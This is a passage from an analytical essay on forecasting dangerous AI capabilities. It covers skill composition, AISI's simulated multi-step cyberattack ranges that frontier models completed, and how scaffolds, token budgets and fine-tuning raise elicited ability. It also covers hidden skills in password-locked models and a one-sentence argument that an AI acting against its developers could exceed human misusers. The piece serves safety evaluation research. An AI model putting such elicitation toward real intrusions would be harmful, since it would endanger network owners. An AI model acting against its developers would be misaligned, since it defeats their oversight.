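Okawa and colleagues also tested small diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in stages. They trained the models on pictures of a large red circle and on variants that changed only its shape, colour or size. Then they asked for a small blue triangle, which differs from every training picture in at least two ways. By about the fourth pass through the data, the models got shape and size roughly right, but they kept colouring things red. They produced the small blue triangle only around the fortieth pass. Progress looked sudden when the researchers multiplied the scores for shape, colour and size, but smooth when they added them.

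Multiplying subskill scores gives the same steep curve as exact-match grading, but one slow skill can cause most of the delay. Suppose a task has ten independent subskills, nine at 99% and one at 5%. The model completes the task less than 5% of the time, although its average subskill score is 90%. If the slow skill improves to 90%, the completion rate rises to 82%. A forecaster who looks only at the average would miss the skill that determines when the model can reliably complete the task.

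Okawa and colleagues caution that their results may not transfer directly to large models. When they repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, the pattern held only partly.

### Pairs, fours and eights of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) connect combinations of skills to scaling laws. They assume that understanding a passage of text takes a random set of skills, and that a model's mistakes on questions about the passage track its excess loss, which is the amount above the lowest achievable loss. Under a widely used scaling law, making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss.

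If two passages are joined, and the pair counts as a failure when the model makes a mistake on either one, the failure rate is at most double that for a single passage. Halving the model's error rate on single passages therefore brings the failure rate for pairs down to at most the original single-passage rate. The joined passage needs twice as many skills, which can be grouped into pairs. So after a tenfold scale-up, the method guarantees that the model is at least as competent with pairs of skills as the smaller model was with single skills. A second tenfold increase extends this to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight.

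Training compute grows roughly with model size times data, so each tenfold scale-up of both takes about a hundred times as much compute. If effective compute grows tenfold to thirtyfold a year, the number of skills a model can combine would double every 16 months to two years. Such steady growth counts against premise 3. Arora and Goyal think "slow emergence" is the more accurate term.

But these are lower bounds, so real models may improve faster. They are also averages over random combinations of skills, so they may not describe a particular dangerous combination. Arora and Goyal say their theory cannot predict how quickly skills will emerge within a single field, such as science or coding. And understanding a passage that involves four skills is easier than carrying out a plan that involves four.

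### When scattered facts join up

A skill can also appear abruptly because of the way facts connect. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on an artificial language with 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. A thing could only have properties from its own class. For example, a telephone can ring but can't walk. The training text contained only some of the possible pairs of things and properties.

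A model's training text can be pictured as a dot for every thing and every property, with a line between two dots whenever the text puts them together. At first the lines form many small clusters. Beyond a critical number of lines, most of the clusters merge into one large network, a change called percolation. The model can then infer pairs it has never seen. For example, it can infer that lawyers can probably walk from the properties they share with other people, even if the text never mentions lawyers walking.

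With E things and K properties, the islands merge at about √(E × K) lines. One class in the experiment had 90 things and 1,800 properties, so the threshold was about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. The formula also implies that a language with four times as many properties should need twice as much training before the change, and the experiments matched this.

However, the results differed for another task that used the same knowledge, putting scrambled sentences back in order. With four times as many properties, this skill took about eight times as long to appear, and the pattern changed again when the researchers doubled the number of things. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation yet. They knew which structures to measure because they had designed the language, whereas a forecaster studying a real model would have to guess.

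### Training on parts and training on wholes

A model that has every subskill a task requires may still fail to combine them. Several recent experiments tested whether reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards correct results, teaches models to do this.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained one copy of a small model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another copy on sequences of operations. The first copy often got better at single operations but gained little or nothing on mixed sequences, while the second improved on sequences without getting worse at single operations. The gap was widest on a task that required working along several branches and then merging the results. Both copies were nearly perfect at the individual operations, but the first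 copy's score on the whole task soon fell to almost zero as problems got longer.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports an even clearer failure. Reinforcement learning on chained algebra problems did not help a model that had all the separate skills but had never seen an example of chaining. When the model had first seen two-part chains, the same training improved its performance on chains of three to five parts. The paper notes that this conflicts with a 2025 result by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to compose skills it already had.

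*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) also reports a more positive result. A model that had to reach a target number by combining given numbers learned to reuse familiar sub-calculations in arrangements it had not seen in training. It mastered balanced arrangements, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before lopsided ones, such as a × (b + (c × d)).

A forecaster who knows a model's score on every subskill may still misjudge how well it does the whole task, because that depends on how the model was trained, which the developer knows but outsiders often don't. AI companies that want to sell capable agents have a good reason to train them on complete tasks.

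### A 32-step simulated attack

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks by themselves. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the systems' failures included losing track of the state of the operation and not recovering from simple errors. Tests of single skills can miss these problems, which arise when a system has to carry out many steps in sequence.

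The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on whole attack sequences in simulated networks called "cyber ranges". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In results from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts.

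The simplest way to predict completions from the averages is to assume that every step has the same chance of success, q, and that a run ends at its first failure. The average number of completed steps is then q + q² + … + q³², and the chance of finishing all 32 steps is q³².

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| Fitted success rate per step | 95.3% | 97.6% |
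| Predicted full completions | 22% | 46% |
| Actual full completions | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The method predicts about seven completions in the 20 runs, but there were three. If the fitted rates were exactly right, three or fewer completions would occur by chance about 5% of the time. But the rates are uncertain. Under this model, Mythos Preview's ten-run average has a typical sampling error of about 3.6 steps. If its true average were 18.5 steps instead of 22, the predicted completion rate would be 31%, almost exactly the observed rate.

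Difficult steps partway through could also explain the shortfall. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18, close to Opus 4.6's average of 16. If every step were equally hard, failed runs would have stopped earlier on average, after about 13 steps for Mythos Preview and 12 for Opus 4.6. Failures therefore seem to have been concentrated later in the sequence than they would be with equally hard steps, though ten runs per model is limited evidence.

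Average progress is a poor measure of how often runs finish. An average of 16 steps could mean that every run stopped at step 16, or that half the runs finished and the other half failed immediately.

A bottleneck also hides how well a model would do on later steps. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

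A newer checkpoint of the same model soon did better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three completions of The Last Ones to six could be luck. If two equally capable checkpoints had nine successes between them, the newer one would have six or more about 18% of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that the two versions also caused confusion, because some people judged the model by tests of the earlier one.

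### Scores on the parts

AISI also tests cyber skills in isolation. In April, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had been that hard and had allowed only one try, the model would have finished the range about 0.004% of the time. It finished 30% of the time, presumably because most steps were easier than the expert tasks or because it could recover from a failed try. A few weeks later, single-skill results could have led to a forecast that was too high. AISI reported that the model had succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in its single-skill suite, but even the newer checkpoint failed four of its ten runs at The Last Ones.

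Scores on isolated tasks did help to rank the models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.4 had not finished it. A forecaster could reasonably have expected the model with the higher expert-task score to do better on The Last Ones, but would have had trouble predicting its completion rate from that score.

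A better method is to test each step within the full task. An evaluator could complete the first 16 steps, let the model try step 17 many times, and do the same for every other step. This would reveal a bottleneck even if the model had never finished the range. This method resembles the partial hints that van Adrichem and colleagues used, and it answers premise 3 for any hazard that people can already describe as a sequence of steps.

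He and colleagues derived a bound on the failure rate that such tests can guarantee. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of single-step tests. If the tests match the mix of situations that arise in a real 32-step run, its chance of failing the whole run is at most 32%. If some situation is ten times as common in real runs as in the tests, the bound rises above 100% and so guarantees nothing. A model working alone creates its own situations, including confused ones that an evaluator would not think to set up. On tasks with branches, where the model also has to choose what to do next, even perfect scores on single operations do not rule out failure.

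### Steps that depend on each other and routes around them

Multiplying step scores also assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose half of a model's runs start with a good plan and succeed at 99% of steps, while the other half start with a poor plan and succeed at 91%. The average is 95%, which would give the model a 19% chance of finishing 32 steps if the steps were independent. It would actually finish 39% of the time, because most of the successes come from runs with a good plan.

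The formula from Okawa and colleagues also treats every subskill as essential, but a model may be able to replace a weak skill with a strong one. If it can't find a subtle solution, it might write a program that tries thousands of crude ones. A model can also make up for weak skills by having several routes to the same goal. A ten-step route with an 80% chance of success at each step works 11% of the time, but a model with ten such independent routes has a 68% chance that at least one will work. These possibilities are the strongest argument that mediocre skills can add up to a serious hazard, and an evaluator who tested only the expected route would miss the hazard.

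People can also make up for a model's weak subskill. In the earlier example with nine strong subskills and one weak one, a user who can do the weak part raises the completion rate from under 5% to about 91%. The hazard then appears well before the model can complete the task alone, and when it appears depends on who has access to the model.

Researchers with a good idea of a task's parts may still break it down badly. Lubana and colleagues give the example of 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 are each off by one in a single digit, so a digit-by-digit score treats them as equally good, even though 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21. Someone who understands addition can fix the score by giving more weight to the first digit. Nobody has a comparable understanding of what makes a long attack succeed. Boaz Barak worries that people can break some tasks down only after something has solved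 them, and that worry applies here too.

### Combinations nobody has named

Premise 4 raises a different problem. A forecaster cannot measure the parts of a combination that nobody has thought of, and there are too many combinations to check. Ten skills make 1,013 combinations of two or more, and an eleventh skill more than doubles that number. Arora and Goyal suppose that language involves tens of thousands of skills. Even 10,000 skills make more than 400 trillion groups of four, and an evaluator who tested a million groups a day would need over a million years to test them all. Most would be harmless, but nobody could test every group to find the ones that aren't.

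AI models already find combinations of steps that people overlook. In an AISI experiment, a model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user of a computing system could reach other users' data. The tokens used to find it cost under £150. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by naming outcomes instead of combinations of subskills. "Takes control of a protected company network" covers every route to that result, including routes nobody has imagined. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run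 they completed, using routes AISI had not intended.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes. It also reports that the model's cyber safeguards were switched off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show how the public version would do against a defended company.

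It does show that an evaluator can measure a hazard without listing the combinations that lead to it. But an evaluator who can measure an outcome can't necessarily forecast when it will happen. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised AISI, although AISI had named the outcome and built the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated failures gave little indication of how close the next models were to succeeding. Testing the individual steps might have shown more, but on a range with no planned route, nobody knows in advance which steps to test.

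Naming outcomes also works only for harms that someone has imagined. There are far fewer kinds of harm than combinations of skills, so a list of harms can cover much more of the danger than a list of combinations, but nobody can show that it is complete. Developers can ask a finished model to search for dangerous uses of its own skills, as AISI did with the computing system. That may uncover a hazard before criminals do, but it can't forecast the hazard before training because the model must already be trained.

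## Elicitation techniques discovered after release

A finished model can still surprise its testers, because its score depends on how they run it. Testers usually run a model inside a scaffold, or harness, software that gives the model tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared scaffolds on one benchmark with the model fixed. Claude Opus 4.5 relied on reading images 3% of the time with one scaffold and 62% of the time with another. The paper concludes that nobody can cleanly separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, because the scaffold limits which approaches are available and the model determines how well it uses them.

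A claim about what a model can do therefore has to name an elicitation method and a budget. Let s(m, b) be the model's success rate on some task with method m and budget b, where the budget might be tokens, attempts or money. Tested ability is the success rate that testers got with the method and budget they used. Reachable ability is the highest rate that anyone could get today with any existing method at an affordable budget. Lifetime ability is the highest rate that anyone will get while the model remains in use, with whatever methods people have found and whatever budgets they can afford by then. So

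tested ability ≤ reachable ability ≤ lifetime ability.

By working harder, testers can find everything a model can do with the methods and prices available at release. Over the model's lifetime, new methods and falling prices let people get more out of it.

Testers sometimes choose test conditions that they know will understate what a model can do. AISI did this in some cyber tests by capping them at 2.5 million tokens and using a simple scaffold. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate how long a task they could handle. The capped scores are useful for comparing models but much less useful for judging how dangerous any one model is.

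### Lower bounds and upper bounds

The argument that some of these surprises are unforecastable has three premises:

1. The harm people can do with a model depends on its lifetime ability.
2. Lifetime ability depends partly on methods that nobody has invented at release.
3. Testers can use only methods that exist.

No test at release can establish how dangerous a model will become. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts much of this. It warns that a technique discovered later may reveal that a model was released with too few safeguards. It also finds no clear point at which testers have done enough, because there is always some further way to improve a model's score.

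Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that current evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. If a model completes a task, it can do at least that much. If it fails, testers have learned only that their methods failed, and a different scaffold or more training might succeed. More testing of the current kind cannot produce an upper bound, they argue, because no principled method shows whether testers have drawn out everything the model can do. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might even pick up the missing pieces from material in its prompt.

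When a model fails a test for a skill, the failure is evidence that it lacks the skill, but the strength of that evidence depends on the test. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some skill. If the test would reveal the skill 90% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to 9%. If the test would reveal it only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 41%. Barnett and Thiergart are right that the chance never reaches zero, but a forecaster doesn't need it to. However, nobody knows how often a test using current methods would reveal a skill that later methods could bring out.

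### GPT-4 Turbo and the buffer overflows

One example is GPT-4 Turbo's score on CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark that includes finding and exploiting software flaws. Meta reported a score of 5% on the tests about buffer overflows, a common type of programming error. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, then ran the same model in a new scaffold, and it scored 71% with one attempt and 100% with repeated attempts.

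Glazunov and Brand (2024), who reported the new results, think Meta's set-up was unrealistically hard. Meta had given the model a whole source file and asked for a single answer, with no room to reason. The new scaffold gave the model up to 16 steps in which to reason at length, browse the code, run programs and inspect them in a debugger. It also checked each answer automatically.

Extra attempts alone did not produce the gain. With Meta's prompt, 20 attempts raised the score only to 20%, all of it partial credit. The scaffold also needed a capable model. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21% after 20 attempts with the scaffold and 19% without it. Small details also mattered. Adding one sentence stating the task's aim raised the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from 26% to as much as 72%.

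The gain was much smaller on a second set of tests, about memory corruption. After Glazunov and Brand removed an easy unintended solution and used the same crash detector for both methods, the scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 26% to 32%. With 20 attempts, the score rose from 32% to 55%.

The buffer overflow case is strong evidence that a model's tested ability can be far below the ability it can reach, but it is weak evidence for premise 2 because a better-equipped tester could have found most of this skill at the time. Project Zero had been working on the scaffold since mid-2023, before Meta published the benchmark, and step-by-step reasoning and tool use were already familiar.

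### Gains recorded up to 2023

Older models provide better examples of methods that arrived after release. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected results on such methods and converted them to a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C scores as well with some enhancement as a model trained with compute C′ scores without it, then

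compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

In 2021, a year after GPT-3's release, researchers had it write 100 solutions to each maths word problem and submitted the one rated highest by a second model, which they had trained to rate solutions. A 6-billion-parameter version with the second model beat a 175-billion-parameter version without it, a gain of more than 26. In 2023, a scaffold called LATS raised GPT-3.5's score on a programming test above that of GPT-4 with ordinary prompting, although GPT-4 had probably taken ten times as much compute to train. The scaffold used about 80 times as much compute per problem.

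Most enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

The individual numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the researchers whose papers they relied on may have chosen tests that favoured their own methods. If larger models barely do better on a test, even a modest improvement counts as an enormous gain. One estimate for a maths benchmark was 1,200,000, and Davidson and colleagues say that some such estimates seem implausibly high. They could give no figure for many agent scaffolds, because no model could attempt the tasks without one.

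It is also unclear how much of the later progress could have been foreseen in 2020. Davidson and colleagues describe one technique, generating many answers and choosing the best, as obvious. Someone testing GPT-3 at release might well have thought of it, even if nobody had yet shown how well it would work.

### Recent gains from better scaffolds

Scaffolds still make a large difference. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

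AI models can now build the scaffolds too. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave stronger models 195 labelled examples and asked them to write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. On four tests of reasoning about what other people believe and want, the best scaffold raised the average score from 0.49 to 0.91. Much of the gain came from moving work out of the model and into ordinary code. On one test, the stronger models found that fixed rules could produce the answers. The scaffold was then doing the task, so it would be odd to say that the model had hidden skill. For misuse, though, this distinction doesn't matter, because the harm to a victim is the same whichever part of the system does the work.

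A better scaffold may raise a model's score by making it succeed more often at tasks it could already do occasionally, or by letting it do new tasks. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, separated these effects by giving models many attempts at each task. On LawBench, a test of predicting criminal charges, a better scaffold raised a model's score by 25 percentage points with one attempt but by only 3 points with 64 attempts. The old scaffold had solved 53 of 100 tasks at least once. The new one solved 49 of those and 7 others. A forecaster who had looked at the rare successes under the old scaffold could have predicted most of the new one's gain.

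Repeated tests with an old scaffold would have badly underestimated a model's ability to answer a question about who produced the film *Blow Out*. The old scaffold repeated the original question as its second search, so in 128 attempts the model never found the page with the answer. The new scaffold searched for a name it had just found, and the model answered correctly 122 times out of 128. By the usual statistical rule, 128 failures in a row suggest a success rate below about 2.3%, but that limit held only for the model with the old scaffold.

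### Larger budgets for unchanged models

A simpler way to get more out of a model is to let it work for longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the institute and the security firm Irregular ran with unusually large token budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling.

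AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on longer simulated attacks by up to 59%, and required no technical skill from the operator. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview's performance on these attacks was still rising at the 100-million-token limit, and expected it to keep rising beyond that. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) later analysed a newer checkpoint of the model. Its average progress on the 32-step attack levelled off before the limit, at a high level but short of all 32 steps.

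The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that with 2.5 million tokens, leading models had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at that budget. A forecaster who relied on the small-budget tests would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

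Outside cybersecurity, the results are mixed. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published tests normally use with much larger ones. The last column below divides each gain by the size of the budget increase, so that a small gain from a small increase isn't mistaken for a lack of effect.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
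|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

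The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. In half of the runs, the models also learned whether each answer was correct, which nearly doubled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. That would explain why it helps so much with hacking and hardly at all with medical advice. Within cybersecurity, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) similarly found that a larger budget improved results on attack tasks but not meaningfully on a test of investigating attacks, where models often kept searching after missing the key clue.

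Running a model for longer is an existing method, so these results mostly show the gap between tested and reachable ability. But that gap can cause a surprise later if prices fall. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 each on average. If the price per token fell to a tenth, $10 would buy 500 million tokens. The model in AISI's example would then gain about another 18 points if its trend continued. A forecaster could estimate this part of lifetime ability from price trends, without knowing about future inventions.

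### Fine-tuning as an estimate of the ceiling

One reply to the argument is that testers can train a model directly on the dangerous skill and treat the result as an upper limit on the model's capability. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing the weights (the trained parameters) of its gpt-oss models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an adversary with technical expertise, relevant data and a compute budget of millions of dollars. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

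The trained model improved on many biology tests but still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training on that task. Choosing the most common answer from many copies of the model did not improve results on the two biology tests where OpenAI tried it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the model had not reached the "High" threshold in either field.

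This is much better evidence than a test of the released version alone. Few people trying to misuse the model could match OpenAI's effort, so the result probably covers most of what they could do with methods available in 2025. It is still an estimate of what the model can be made to do, and OpenAI could only try methods it knew about.

Fine-tuning also needs something to train on, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can't collect examples of an undiscovered type of attack. This objection is weaker for reinforcement learning when a computer can grade the results, because the model needs practice problems and a check for success rather than worked solutions. The model could in principle learn an attack that no human has seen. But the practice problems have to resemble the real hazard, and a model that never solves any of them gets no reward to learn from.

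*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) offers a way to check how well fine-tuning reveals hidden skills. Researchers train a model to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password, then measure how much of the skill fine-tuning recovers without the password. Because they know what they hid, they can tell when fine-tuning has missed something. According to the paper, fine-tuning does not help estimate the gains from tools or scaffolds, or from very large training runs that teach new skills. A tester would have to combine fine-tuning with those methods, and the number of possible combinations is very large.

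### Curves that level off

Testers can also plot success against budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is a lower bound. If it has levelled off, more budget probably won't help, and testers may think they have found the limit of the model's ability.

When a model's scores level off, evaluators have found the limit of only one elicitation method. Glazunov and Brand expected scores with Meta's prompt to level off at about 50% however often they repeated it, because it produced only partial solutions. But the same model reached 100% with the new scaffold. The *Blow Out* question is a more extreme case, since the old scaffold's curve was flat at zero. McFadyen and colleagues therefore warn that a flat curve in their own tests does not rule out larger gains with other scaffolds.

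Budget curves are most useful when the obstacle is cost. If a curve shows that a model needs 50 million tokens rather than 2 million, a forecaster can try to estimate when that many tokens will become cheap. The curves are expensive to measure, though, and AISI is still developing ways to predict large-budget performance from cheaper runs.

### Past gains as a guide to future ones

A forecaster who can't name the next elicitation method can still learn from the gains that earlier methods produced. Davidson and colleagues had 13 estimates of compute-equivalent gain. If future methods came from the same distribution, each new one would have a 1 in 14 chance of beating all 13, and there would be a 43% chance (10/23) that at least one of the next ten did. A forecaster therefore should not treat the largest past gain as a limit.

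The calculation depends on new methods resembling old ones, and it does not estimate how far a new record would exceed the old one. It also treats methods separately, although people combine them. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined gains are much smaller than the product of the individual gains, but they had too little data to check and did not know whether there was any upper limit.

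*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tests this more directly, using thousands of models that developers had improved after pre-training. For each level of pre-training compute, it estimates the score that only the best 2% of models exceeded. It fits this boundary to models from one period and checks it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks the boundary remained stable, and the share of newer models below it was within 2 percentage points of the 98% target. On difficult maths problems the boundary kept rising.

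This is encouraging, but the four stable benchmarks may be the easy cases. On knowledge-heavy tests, models were already close to the boundary before post-training, so new methods had little room to help. They had much more room in maths, where the forecast was worse. The main checks also extended only about three months ahead. The researchers acknowledge that a new kind of training recipe could raise the boundary, in which case their method would reveal the change only after it had happened.

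Developers can also leave a margin for future gains, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. This margin works when better elicitation turns occasional success into frequent success, as it mostly did on LawBench. It would not have helped with the buffer overflow tests, where Glazunov and Brand got no full solutions when they reran Meta's prompt.

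### What misusers can afford

The strongest objection to premise 1 is that misusers won't find or use every possible method. The risk of misuse depends on the best results they will actually get, and testers may be able to do better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* takes this view when it advises testers to aim to match the effort of a motivated bad actor. Barnett and Thiergart agree that this approach could work in principle and think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but they doubt that testers can outdo a state with specialist staff and secret methods.

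But several of the gains above required few resources. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved an openly available model's score on a beginners' hacking benchmark by more than 40% relative to its starting point. They used no outside help and only eight GPU-hours, equivalent to one hour on a machine with eight AI chips. The result shows that a small amount of computing can make a test score out of date, but not that the same effort would enable a serious attack, because the tasks came from a competition for high-school students.

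A lack of skill doesn't reliably stop people either, because only the inventor of a method needs the skill. Once someone publishes a scaffold, other people can download it, and Qian and colleagues show that a strong model can write one. Limited means can still hold people back when a method requires rare data or expert judgement. Wallace and colleagues thought that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. Making many attempts is also less useful on a live network than in a test, because the system may lock attackers out after a few failures.

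Barnett and Thiergart argue that the limits on human misusers would be irrelevant to an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes, because the system might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out.

### Models that developers can withdraw and models they cannot

The longer a model stays available, the more its lifetime ability matters. If people can reach a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can monitor how they use it and restrict access when someone finds a dangerous new method. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI monitor a model and maintain safety measures throughout its life, and protect it against theft until they retire it or release it publicly.

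A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them. Anyone with a copy can keep it, modify it and try new elicitation methods as they appear. Wallace and colleagues cite developers' inability to intervene meaningfully after release as a reason to examine such models differently.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone finds a method that makes a particular model dangerous. The chance of this happening at least once in five years is 41%, however people get access to the model. If the developer retests the model with new methods every three months and needs another month to restrict access, the danger lasts at most four months, provided the retest detects it. If the weights are public, the danger lasts until defences improve enough to make the method harmless.

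The difference between private and public models is smaller in practice. Thieves can make a private model public by releasing its weights, and Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that determined states could already steal the weights of leading models. A public model may also add little danger if better ones are available. Wallace and colleagues found that on most of their biology tests, another public model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. New elicitation methods often help larger models more, so people looking for the most dangerous system may move on from an old one. But a method that works on many public models makes them all more dangerous at once, and nobody can withdraw them.

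The two kinds of release therefore call for different forecasts. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, it may be enough to predict which capabilities people will elicit before the next retest, and the evidence on past gains covers roughly that period for some skills. A developer that publishes the weights has to predict the effect of years of new methods, and no study has tested a forecast of elicitation gains that far ahead.

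## The argument that future ideas cannot be predicted

The argument about elicitation relied on methods that nobody had invented when testers examined a model. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper made a similar but far more general argument. He was attacking historicism, his name for the belief that social scientists can find laws or trends in history and use them to predict where societies are heading. Marxism was his main example, because its followers claimed to know that socialism would inevitably replace capitalism.

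### Popper's argument

Popper's preface sets out the argument in five statements, of which the first three contain the reasoning:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

He concluded that there can be no science of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism collapses.

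Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept it. The steam engine and the contraceptive pill changed how whole societies lived, and both depended on knowledge that earlier generations lacked.

Popper's short defence of premise 2 is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the preface, uses the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. The essay adds that Popper did not consider this short version a logical proof, but said he had developed one in separate work.

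As Popper acknowledged, the argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it. It still allows conditional predictions. An economist can say that if a government makes bakers sell bread for less than it costs to make, they will bake less, without claiming to know whether any government will do so. The argument also allows some unconditional predictions. Everyone who will be 70 in forty years is 30 now, so the number of 70-year-olds then cannot exceed the number of 30-year-olds alive today, whatever doctors discover.

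### Why a predictor cannot know its own future results

Popper published the fuller proof in *The Open Universe* (1982). He gave some of the credit to the mathematician Alan Turing, who had written or spoken to him about it around 1950. By a predictor he meant any person or machine that works out future events from scientific laws and facts about the present. Suppose someone asks a predictor at noon what new results it will have reached by one o'clock. A simplified version of the proof runs as follows:

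1. What the predictor knows at one o'clock depends on everything it does after noon, including its work on this question.
2. If it answers by tracing its own future steps, the tracing takes at least as long as the steps themselves.
3. The answer then arrives at one o'clock or later, too late to be a prediction.
4. If it finds a quicker route and has the answer at half past twelve, it already has the result at half past twelve, so this was not something it would learn only at one o'clock.
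5. Predictors that share their results act as one large predictor, so no society can predict its own future knowledge either.

A machine that writes out multiples of seven does have a quicker route, since it can calculate that the thousandth multiple is 7,000 without listing the first 999. But it then already has the thousandth multiple. Step 4, the short argument from the preface, deals with such cases.

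The proof applies only to a predictor's own results. A teacher can predict that a class will learn to solve quadratic equations, because the teacher already knows how. If two research groups keep their work secret, the one that is ahead may be able to predict what the other will find. Step 5 rules out prediction only within a group whose members share what they know. Humanity as a whole has no one further ahead who could predict its discoveries in this way.

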